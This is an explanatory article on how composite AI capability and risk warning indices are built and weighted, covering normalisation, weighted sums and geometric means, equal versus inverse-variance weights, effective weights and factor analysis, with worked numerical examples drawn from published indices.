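# Weighting schemes for composite AI capability and risk warning indices

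## How separate signals become an index and an alarm

A composite warning index combines several measurements of artificial intelligence (AI), called signals, into one number, and raises an alarm when that number, or its rate of growth, passes a level that the index's builders chose beforehand. A signal may be a benchmark score (the result of a standard test of what AI models can do), the result of a test for a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks, or a monthly count of incidents. No single signal covers the whole subject, and among thirty signals there will nearly always be one that is rising and one that is flat. To add them up, the builders must choose weights, which set how much each signal counts. Two builders who use the same data but different weights can get alarms many months apart, and one of them may get no alarm.

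Composite indices long predate concern about AI. Statisticians use them to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or exposure to disasters. The main manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook leaves out the "composite leading indicators" that economists use to spot turns in the business cycle, because these rest on quite different statistical methods. The best-developed guidance is therefore about comparing countries, whereas a warning index has to track how one thing changes over time. Most of the guidance also applies to warning indices, but some of it fails in ways that matter for an alarm.

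### Choosing the signals

The OECD advises index builders to start from what they want to measure, regardless of which data are available. AI capability and risk are easy to confuse. Capability signals record what models can do, while risk signals record harm or the conditions that allow it, including incidents, safeguards that failed under test, and the number of people or systems exposed. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), borrows a rule of thumb from national security work, where analysts often treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A model that speeds up the writing of attack code raises the threat by giving better tools to people who already mean harm. The damage also depends on how well the targets are defended and what they control, which no benchmark score measures.

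A highly capable AI model can still pose a low risk. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tests models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control dangers, and publishes a Risk Index for each danger alongside separate scores for capability and safety. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, models that reason at length before answering scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Yet OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, some of which matched or beat human experts on biology tests, kept a low Risk Index for all four dangers. An index made only of capability signals would have ranked them among the most worrying.

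Risk signals have their own weakness, because they depend on who reports and classifies each incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared AI models with human readers at sorting incident reports. The models did substantially worse than the human baseline at assigning EU AI Act risk levels. With refined prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat that baseline on a pilot sample. A count of "high-risk incidents" produced this way could therefore jump because someone edited a prompt.

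### Putting the signals on one scale

Adding a percentage to a count makes no sense, so the builder first normalises the signals, or converts them to a common scale. The OECD describes nine families of normalisation methods, three of which cover most proposals for AI. To see how these three differ, suppose a benchmark score has gone 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 over five quarters.

- Min-max subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. The latest score becomes (70 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 1.
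- The z-score subtracts the mean, here 50, and divides by the standard deviation, here 14.1. The latest score becomes 1.41.
- Distance to a danger level fixes a starting point and a level that the builders would consider dangerous, say 30 and 80. The latest score becomes (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.8.

Min-max scaling and z-scores work well for ranking countries, where the spread among countries is what matters. When used to track a signal over time, they can hide how fast it is rising. If the builder recomputes the minimum and maximum every quarter, the latest value of any steadily rising series is always exactly 1, whether the series rises quickly or slowly. Similarly, if a series rises in a straight line, the z-score of its latest point, computed from the whole history, never exceeds the square root of 3 (about 1.73), however steep the line, so an alarm set at 2 would not go off even after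 decades of growth.

An alarm therefore almost always needs reference points that are fixed in some way. In INFORM Risk, an index of the risk of humanitarian crisis in 191 countries, the minimum and maximum come from ten years of data, with outliers removed, so that scores remain comparable from year to year (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*). *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an index of AI autonomy in which each of ten capability scales runs from a strong existing baseline to a target such as the performance of an expert team. Its scales stop at 0 and 1, so a signal that has reached its ceiling cannot raise the index further. Distance to a danger level suits warning best, because I(t) = 1 then has a plain meaning, but setting the danger level requires judgement.

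### Adding them up

By far the most common rule is a weighted sum:

I(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t), with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here I(t) is the index at time t, each x is a normalised signal, and each w is the non-negative weight on that signal. An invented example with three signals shows the arithmetic, using distance to a danger level.

| Signal | Start | Danger level | Now | Normalised | Weight | Contribution |
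| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 30 | 80 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous-capability tests passed (%) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Incidents per month | 15 | 165 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The index is 0.56, below the alarm threshold of 0.6. Next quarter the benchmark score reaches 75, the models pass 25% of the dangerous-capability tests, and incidents stay at 45. The index rises to 0.64 and the alarm goes off. Equal weights on the three signals would have given 0.47 and then 0.53, both below the threshold.

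The OECD points out that the weights in a sum are rates of exchange between signals, although people tend to read them as statements of importance. In the table, one more point on the benchmark adds 0.5/50 = 0.01 to the index, and one more incident a month adds 0.2/150, or about 0.0013. The builder has in effect made one benchmark point worth 7.5 incidents a month. If the builder lowers the danger level for incidents from 165 to 90, the rate falls to 3.75, even though the weights stay the same. This is one way a signal's effective weight, its influence in practice, can differ from its stated weight.

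When an index adds up weighted signals, a low signal can offset a high one. In the OECD handbook's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted measures gets the same total as a country that scores 6 on all four. This is a drawback for a warning index, because one extreme signal may call for an alarm even when the other three are low. A sum also can't account for signals that make each other worse. The handbook gives the example of air pollution, where several acidifying gases together harm plants more than their separate effects would suggest. High capability and broken safeguards in an AI model seem to compound each other in the same way.

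*The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (Bureau of AI, 2026) shows compensation in a live index. It combines five parts on a scale where 0 is the day ChatGPT launched and 100 is the point at which AI would effectively be in charge. The Bureau is a small website on AI governance, so its index serves here as an example of construction and is weak evidence about AI. The weights are 32% for what AI does on its own, 22% for what it can do, 20% for how much people rely on it, 14% for what it has broken, and 12% for money and compute. The October scores, in the same order, were 65.3, 51.0, 24.8, 16.5 and 54.3, which give a weighted total of 45.9. That month, the score for money and compute rose by 3.4 points, which after weighting offset a 2.9-point fall in the score for what AI has broken. The Bureau then deducts 5.4 points for AI rules in force, which leaves 40.5, so the design also lets regulation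 offset capability.

A weighted geometric mean limits compensation. It raises each signal to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so the OECD's lopsided country scores 2.14 while the even one still scores 6. Chojecki uses this rule because it penalises lopsided AI systems, which makes sense when assessing whether a system is generally capable. The rule suits a warning poorly because it leans towards the low values, and a single signal at zero makes the whole index zero. To avoid this, the INFORM developers reverse the scores so that low numbers mean high risk, take the geometric mean, and reverse the result. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek call this a smart use of the mathematics. With the data and weights in the table above, the sum gives 0.56, the plain geometric mean 0.49 and the reversed one 0.63, so only the reversed version passes 0.6.

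### Where the weights come from

There are five main ways to set the weights. Equal weighting gives every signal the same weight. Inverse-variance weighting makes each signal's weight proportional to one divided by its variance, so noisier signals count for less. Factor analysis and item response theory assume that a hidden quantity, such as general capability, drives the signals, and estimate the weights from patterns in the data. Expert weighting uses specialists' judgments of how much each signal should count. Threat-model weighting starts from a description of how a particular harm would come about and gives more weight to signals that track the steps towards it.

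Most composite indices use equal weights, according to the OECD, which regards weights as value judgements whatever method produces them. The OECD tried several methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Patents received 17% of the weight under factor analysis and 9% when experts compared the measures in pairs. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with the experts' weights, while Finland came first with every method. An index that includes two signals of nearly the same thing gives that thing the weight of both. The JRC auditors of INFORM treat a correlation above 0.95 as a sign of this double counting. With so many choices open to the people who build them, composites can mislead and are easy to manipulate, according to an OECD working paper, *Composite Indicators of Country Performance*.

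### When the alarm goes off

A level alarm goes off when the index I(t) passes a threshold. A growth alarm goes off when the index rises by more than a set amount over a period such as a year. The Bureau of AI's published monthly readings show that the two can go off more than a year apart. Suppose the level alarm is set at 40 and the growth alarm at a rise of 15 points in twelve months. The growth alarm would have gone off in May 2025, when the index stood at 22.6, up from 6.1 a year earlier. The level alarm would have gone off 17 months later, in October 2026. By then annual growth had dropped to 11.5 points, and the growth alarm would have been off for months. The index rose that October, but the Bureau's projected date for the end of human control moved one month later, to December 2031.

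Growth alarms are also more sensitive to changes in the data. The Bureau's index jumped by 3.5 points in January 2025, when it first included figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models. The new data may account for some of the apparent acceleration.

Three quantities describe how well an alarm works. The false alarm rate is how often it goes off when the change it is meant to detect has not happened. The miss rate is how often the change happens without setting off the alarm. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the event it warns of. Lowering the threshold generally gives more lead time and fewer misses but more false alarms. Even a 5% chance of a false alarm at each monthly check produces about six false alarms on average over ten uneventful years. Economists who forecast the business cycle combine surveys partly to reduce the risk of false signals.

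A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which many distortions leave unchanged, but an alarm can also depend on the scores' levels and the size of the steps between them. Suppose three successive leading models score 40, 50 and 60, which is steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1,600, 2,500 and 3,600. The order is the same, but the second step is now larger than the first, so an alarm triggered by acceleration could go off. Shared errors can also affect an alarm without changing the ranking. If test questions leak into the training data of every new model and raise all their scores by five points, those models keep the same ranks but the alarm comes early. The usual robustness check measures how much the ranks move when the weights change, so it cannot detect either problem.

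Most existing AI indices are for comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models by their average benchmark score, with a Risk Index built from six tests of high-risk behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Chojecki's index places systems on a scale of autonomy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index for both comparing models and tracking trends. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to track competition among laboratories.

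Concordia's Risk Indices are closer to a warning because they are meant to track risk over time. In the year before the 2025 report, the record high rose by 50% for loss of control and by 17% for chemical risk. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The Bureau of AI goes furthest, giving a danger level and a projected date. But the event at the top of its scale has never happened, so nobody can count the index's misses or measure its lead time. The Bureau can still test how sensitive the index is to its weights. When it moved them by up to 10 points, 80% of the resulting readings fell between 37.8 and 43.5, a range the index takes about six months to cross at the past year's pace.

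## Equal weights and inverse-variance weights

Equal weighting requires no estimation, so a short or noisy history can't distort the weights. Inverse-variance weighting uses the data to give noisier signals less weight. If all the signals measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, this gives the most precise weighted average. AI signals rarely meet those conditions, and even when they do, errors in the estimated variances can cancel the gain over equal weighting.

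### The case for equal weights

When past outcomes are recorded, the main alternative to equal weights is regression, which finds the weights that best predict those outcomes. These weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so they predict new cases less well than they predict the sample, a problem called overfitting. Equal weights can't overfit because they aren't estimated from the sample.

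Much of the evidence comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from test scores and ratings. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the outcome in three of his examples. The regression column gives the correlation for cases not used to estimate the weights.

| Outcome | Cases | Signals | Expert judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
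| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights all had the correct sign, and each of their figures is an average over 10,000 sets. Even random weights beat the judges, although the Oregon judges' figure is based on only 23 students. Equal weights beat regression in the two smaller studies but did worse in the largest. Sample size probably explains much of this, since according to Dawes regression needs 15 to 20 cases per signal to outperform equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric study had 78 cases per signal and the Illinois study had nine.

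Regression would need at least 180 observations, or 45 years of quarterly data, to set the weights for an AI index with twelve signals. It also needs a recorded outcome, and the disasters that most worry the builders of warning indices have never happened. Dawes proposes simple weights for that situation too, provided the builder knows which signals matter and in which direction. He also requires that the signals be on a common scale and that a higher value of each predict a higher outcome, regardless of the values of the others.

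Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives a mathematical reason why equal weights lose so little predictive accuracy. Suppose that k uncorrelated signals, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, predict an outcome on the same scale, and that each signal's true weight β is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Using 0.5 for every signal loses (β − 0.5)² of the outcome's variance on each one. Wainer gives the expected total loss as k/96, but the correct figure is k/48, because a uniform distribution of width 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12 = 1/48. His conclusion still largely holds. With three signals, the true weights would explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights would explain 75%.

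The theorem covers only signals whose true weights are not close to zero and differ by at most a factor of three. Wainer therefore tells builders to drop weak signals and any whose direction is unclear, and to check that the rest correlate positively. A count of AI incidents may not qualify, because a rise in reports can mean more harm or just better monitoring. Laughlin points out in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979) that Wainer tempered his support for equal weights in a 1978 paper.

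These results are also difficult to apply to alarms. Dawes and Wainer measure success by correlation or variance explained. Critics objected that this ignores the consequences of putting people in the wrong category, and Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. A good ranking is not enough for an alarm, because two indices can correlate almost perfectly and still cross a threshold at different times. Suppose that over ten years one signal rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line, while another covers the same range as the square of elapsed time. An index with 80% of its weight on the steady signal and one with 80% on the accelerating signal have a correlation of 0.99, but the first passes 0.5 after 5.5 years and the second about 15 months later.

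### Why equal weights can give unequal influence

A signal's influence depends on its weight, on how much it varies and on how it moves with the other signals. Psychologists in the late 1960s introduced a measure that combines all three:

effective weight of signal i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, I) / var(I)

A signal's effective weight is the covariance between its weighted contribution and the index, divided by the variance of the index. Effective weights add up to 1, though some can be negative.

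Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. Suppose the three measures are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the others. By the formula above, the effective weight of publications is 7/9, or 0.78, and the other two have 0.11 each. The dean can fix this by converting all three to z-scores, which gives them the same variance, but correlation still affects the weights. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their effective weights are 0.39 each and publications fall to 0.23.

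Near-duplicate benchmarks distort an AI index in the same way. In the next table, benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.95, the incident count is unrelated to either, and all three have the same variance.

| Signal | Equal weight | Effective weight | Weight if A and B share one half | Effective weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark A | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Benchmark B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
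| Incidents | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With equal weights, A and B account for 80% of the variation in the index, even though they are nearly a single measurement. They have two thirds of the weight because the benchmark is entered twice, and their share of the variation is larger still because they rise and fall together. Averaging A and B before computing the index restores the balance.

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a related measure, the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one signal stayed fixed. It is never negative, and it works even when the relationship between signal and index is curved. They applied it to six published indices. The Sustainable Society Index of 151 countries gave the same weight to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". Fixing the resources score would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, while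 fixing the "sustainable world" score would have removed less than a tenth. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the stated weights ran from 11% to 33%, but the four signals were so closely correlated that all had roughly equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues also looked for weights that would give each signal its stated importance. In four of the five indices where they tried this, some weights would have had to be negative.

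These calculations compare countries or universities at one moment. In a warning index, the variance comes from change over time, and most AI signals have been rising together. If every signal rises in a straight line, each signal's effective weight is its share of the index's total rise. The steepest signals then get the most weight, and the calculation can't be used to detect duplication. Effective weights computed from quarterly changes are more useful, especially for a growth alarm.

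### Two AI examples

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tests 18 AI models for dangers such as cyber attacks and self-replication, uses equal weights in a composite capability score. The lab rescales each benchmark so that the worst model tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then splits the total weight equally between general benchmarks and benchmarks for the danger in question, and equally among the benchmarks in each group.

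For cyber attacks, the lab lists eleven general benchmarks and four specialised ones. Each group has half the total weight, so each general benchmark has 4.5% and each specialised one 12.5%. A set of questions on IT operations therefore counts 2.75 times as much as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Three of the general benchmarks test coding, two test mathematics and one tests knowledge, so coding has three times the weight of knowledge, though no one chose that ratio.

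The rescaling adds another inequality because the range of scores differs between benchmarks. Scores ran from 72.0 to 98.2 on HumanEval, an older coding test, and from 6.7 to 86.7 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One percentage point on HumanEval therefore adds about three times as much to the composite as one point on AIME. The lab uses the composite to compare models and has separate "yellow lines" and "red lines" for warnings about each danger, so these inequalities do not set off false alarms.

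In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score how close an AI model comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. To favour breadth, they equally weight ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, at 10% each. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

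Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points gained between the two models, and reasoning for 7. Equal weights may be reasonable in a definition of general intelligence, but an index meant to warn of cyber or biological attacks would hardly give hearing the same weight as reasoning. Other weights would also change the total considerably. Both models score zero on long-term memory storage. If that ability counted for 20% and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning counted for 15% each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 68%. Only the second score would trigger an alarm set at 60%.

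Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that under equal weights a model with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still collects nine points for its speed, and he doubts that such a model deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more broadly that any arithmetic mean lets high scores compensate for low ones, which changing the weights wouldn't prevent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more concerned with the researchers' discretion. The psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, but the researchers still choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores, and the paper calls for them to disclose such choices.

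Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this in their original paper. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and accept that the total can mislead. They give the example of a model that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### The derivation of inverse-variance weights

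Suppose several signals measure the same quantity, θ. Each reading is θ plus an error, the errors average zero, and the error of signal i has variance σᵢ². If the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is right on average whatever the weights are. When the errors are independent, its variance is

var = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

The builder wants the weights that minimize the index's variance. Adding a little weight to signal i raises the variance at a rate of 2wᵢσᵢ². If that rate were higher for one signal than for another, shifting weight from the first to the second would reduce the variance. At the minimum, then, wᵢσᵢ² is the same for every signal, so each weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ².

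For two measures whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the variances are 1 and 4, and the inverse-variance weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of the better measure alone. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using only the better measure. Inverse-variance weighting suits cases such as several evaluators running the same dangerous-capability test on the same model with different numbers of attempts.

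Correlated errors change the result. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using past errors to set the weights, and found that the combination could be more accurate than either set by itself. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight on the first forecast is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets 1 − w₁. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the first weight is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 3.2) = 1.33 and the second is −0.33.

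The negative weight makes sense if the premise holds. The noisier measure usually exaggerates a shared error, so a reading far above the steadier measure suggests that both are too high. Subtracting part of the noisier reading cancels some of that error. This could be dangerous in a warning index, because if the noisier signal rises by three points when the danger has grown, and the steadier one hasn't yet moved, the index falls by one point. As *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) sets out, the weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

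The builder could rule out negative weights, which here would put all the weight on the steadier signal. Another option, which Bates and Granger also suggested, is to ignore the correlation and use inverse-variance weights. The table gives the variance of the average for each choice at different values of the true correlation.

| Weights | Variance if correlation is 0 | Variance if correlation is 0.8 |
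| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 and −0.33 | 2.22 | 0.80 |

The weights that are best when the errors have a correlation of 0.8 are the worst of the four if the errors are independent. A builder who is unsure of the correlation takes a large risk by using them.

Accounting for correlation can also correct double counting. With more than two signals, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the table of variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, works through a case with three equally noisy estimates, two of which have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights, about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, cut the variance by 8.7% compared with equal weights. Because the three variances are the same, plain inverse-variance weights would give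 each estimate one third and would not correct the double counting.

### Why AI signals break the premise

The derivation of inverse-variance weights assumes that all the signals measure the same quantity. A benchmark score, an incident count and the number of safeguards that failed under test are not noisy measurements of a single true value. Weighting them by inverse variance still produces a steady index, but that index may not measure anything of interest. A warning index has to detect change early, which depends on how far each signal moves when the change comes as well as on its variance.

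Inverse-variance weights can give odd results when tests differ greatly in size. Among the benchmarks that Shanghai AI Lab uses, MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, has 12,032 questions, GPQA Diamond has 198, and AIME 2024, a mathematics test, has 30. If a model gets about half the answers right on each, the variance due to the choice of questions is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so inverse-variance weights would give MMLU-Pro 98% of the total and AIME about 0.2%. MMLU-Pro does measure its own subject more precisely, but that doesn't justify almost removing mathematics from the index.

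A builder can also easily use the wrong variance. The σ² in the derivation is the variance of measurement error, whereas the variance of a series over time includes real change. Suppose the pass rate on a dangerous-capability test goes 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 over five quarters, and a second test on the same scale fluctuates around 50 with a variance of 25. The rising series has a variance of 200, almost all of it due to the rise. Inverse-variance weights computed from these figures would be 0.11 for the rising test and 0.89 for the flat one, and a builder who kept re-estimating them would cut the rising test's weight further as its pass rate increased. A benchmark on which every new model scores 100% has zero variance and would receive all the weight. To avoid these errors, the builder has to estimate measurement error separately, for example by running the same test on the same model several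 times.

Many index builders unintentionally use a milder form of inverse-variance weighting when they average z-scores with equal weights. A z-score divides a signal by its standard deviation, σ, so each original signal gets a weight proportional to 1/σ. Signals with standard deviations of 1 and 2 are therefore weighted 2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under inverse-variance weighting. Applying inverse-variance weights to the z-scores has no further effect, because every z-scored signal has a variance of 1.

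### The forecast combination puzzle

The premise fits forecasting best, since all the forecasts are estimates of the same number, which eventually becomes known. Even in forecasting, carefully estimated weights often do no better than a simple average. The economists Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research.

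The leading explanation is estimation error. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that when the best weights are close to equal, a simple average can beat weights estimated from data. For example, if two independent measures have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the best weight on the steadier one is 0.59, which gives a variance of 0.590, against 0.610 for equal weights. A builder who knew the true variances would therefore reduce the index's variance by only about 3%. One who estimates them from 20 quarters of data will typically miss the best weight by about 0.11, which adds roughly 0.03 to the variance, more than the 0.02 gained. Estimated weights start to beat equal weights after about 29 quarters, or a little over seven years.

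Claeskens and colleagues extended this in 2016 by accounting for the uncertainty in the estimated weight ŵ, which the usual formula treats as a fixed number. The combined forecast is y₂ + ŵ(y₁ − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts, so it multiplies two uncertain quantities. If ŵ tends to be too high when the gap between the forecasts is large, the combination is biased even though neither forecast is. Its variance can also be higher than the formula implies, so the weights that minimise variance according to the formula may not do so in practice.

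Estimation error may not be the only cause of the forecast combination puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, also blame invalid weighting formulas and the way researchers screen the forecasts beforehand. They find that a method suited to matching the best individual forecast can fail at beating all of them, and vice versa. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute part of the puzzle to tests that often have too little statistical power to detect a real advantage over the simple average. Estimating the forecasting models and the weights more efficiently can remove the puzzle, where feasible.

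The estimation-error argument seems strong for a young AI index. Few AI benchmarks have seven years of comparable results, and an index with a dozen signals requires estimating 12 variances and 66 correlations, compared with two variances in the example above. The forecasting record is a weaker guide. Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe that a simple average treats the forecasts as exchangeable, as if nothing were known that would favour one over another. That is often a fair description of several economists' forecasts of the same inflation rate, but much less so of a knowledge quiz and a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because the builder usually has some idea of which matters more.

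## Weights estimated from correlations: factor analysis and item response theory

Signals that measure the same thing tend to rise and fall together, so a builder with no record of past disasters can still estimate weights from the correlations among the signals. Principal component analysis and factor analysis calculate weights directly from these correlations. Item response theory (IRT), which testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams, does something similar with test scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses it. All three methods give more weight to signals that correlate with the rest. That suits an index of general capability, but it can hurt a warning index, because a danger may show up first in a signal that moves alone.

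### From correlations to weights

The builder first converts every signal to a z-score, so that each has a variance of 1, and puts the correlations between all pairs of signals in a table, R. Principal component analysis then finds the weights v that give the weighted sum the largest variance, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. These weights satisfy

Rv = λv

In words, each signal's weight is proportional to its covariance with the weighted sum. A signal gets a high weight if it moves with the total, which mostly reflects whatever the majority of the signals measure. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the weighted sum. With n signals the equation has n solutions, and the one with the largest λ is the first principal component. Dividing its λ by n gives its share of the total variance. To get the index for a particular model or month, the builder multiplies each z-score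 by its signal's weight and adds the results.

Suppose three benchmarks have correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with a danger signal, such as the number of safeguards that failed under test. The benchmarks are interchangeable, so they share one weight, a, and the danger signal has another, d. The equation becomes

(1 + 0.9 + 0.9)a + 0.2d = λa

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)a + d = λd

The largest solution is λ = 2.86, with d = 0.32a. The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.30 for each benchmark and 0.10 for the danger signal. The first component accounts for 2.86/4, or 72%, of the total variance.

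The danger signal has even less influence than its weight suggests. In a principal component, a signal's effective weight is the square of its entry in v, here 0.03. Equal weights would give the danger signal an effective weight of 0.15. If the number of failed safeguards rises by two standard deviations while the benchmarks do not change, the index rises by 0.19 with the component's weights and by 0.50 with equal weights. The danger signal's weight is so low because it carries information that the benchmarks lack.

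Factor analysis starts from a model of where the correlations come from. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, write each signal as a combination of hidden factors plus an error of its own. With a single factor, F, this is

xᵢ = ℓᵢF + eᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the signal's factor loading and eᵢ is the part of the signal that no other signal shares. If F has a variance of 1, the correlation between two signals is the product of their loadings. The benchmarks correlate at 0.9, so each has a loading of √0.9 ≈ 0.95. The danger signal correlates with each benchmark at 0.2, so its loading is 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21. The factor therefore explains 90% of each benchmark's variance and 4% of the danger signal's.

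To estimate F, the builder weights each signal by its loading divided by the variance of its e. The variance is 0.10 for each benchmark and 0.96 for the danger signal. After rescaling, each benchmark gets 0.33 and the danger signal gets less than 0.01. Factor analysis gives the danger signal less weight here than principal components does because it treats everything the signal does not share with the benchmarks as noise.

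The builder could preserve the danger signal by keeping a second component, which in this example consists almost entirely of that signal. But its eigenvalue is 0.94, and the common Kaiser rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1. Another rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random data of the same size would usually produce. Both rules depend on how much variance the signals share, which need not be related to how much harm a signal might indicate.

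### What factor studies of AI benchmarks find

Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. He kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

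A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates software or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised that this pattern described Anthropic's Claude models, which took the top five places on the component, with GPT-5 at the other end.

Most other studies also find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found it across 591 models, and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, across 156. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used only 19 models with complete scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 configurations of recent leading models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed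 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The exceptions are *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which reports three factors, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which reports eight.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance in first component or factor | Factors kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | – | 3 |
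| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 1 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | – | 8 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 1 |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% | – |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |

For comparison, the first component of human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. The study with eight factors used Kaiser's rule and a target for total variance explained. In Zhu's own data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to keep a second factor under parallel analysis.

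Much of this agreement probably comes from differences in release date. Newer models generally outperform older ones across benchmarks, so any two benchmarks that span several years will correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, although the uncertainty range for the drop included zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor among older open models appeared to be a proxy for model size.

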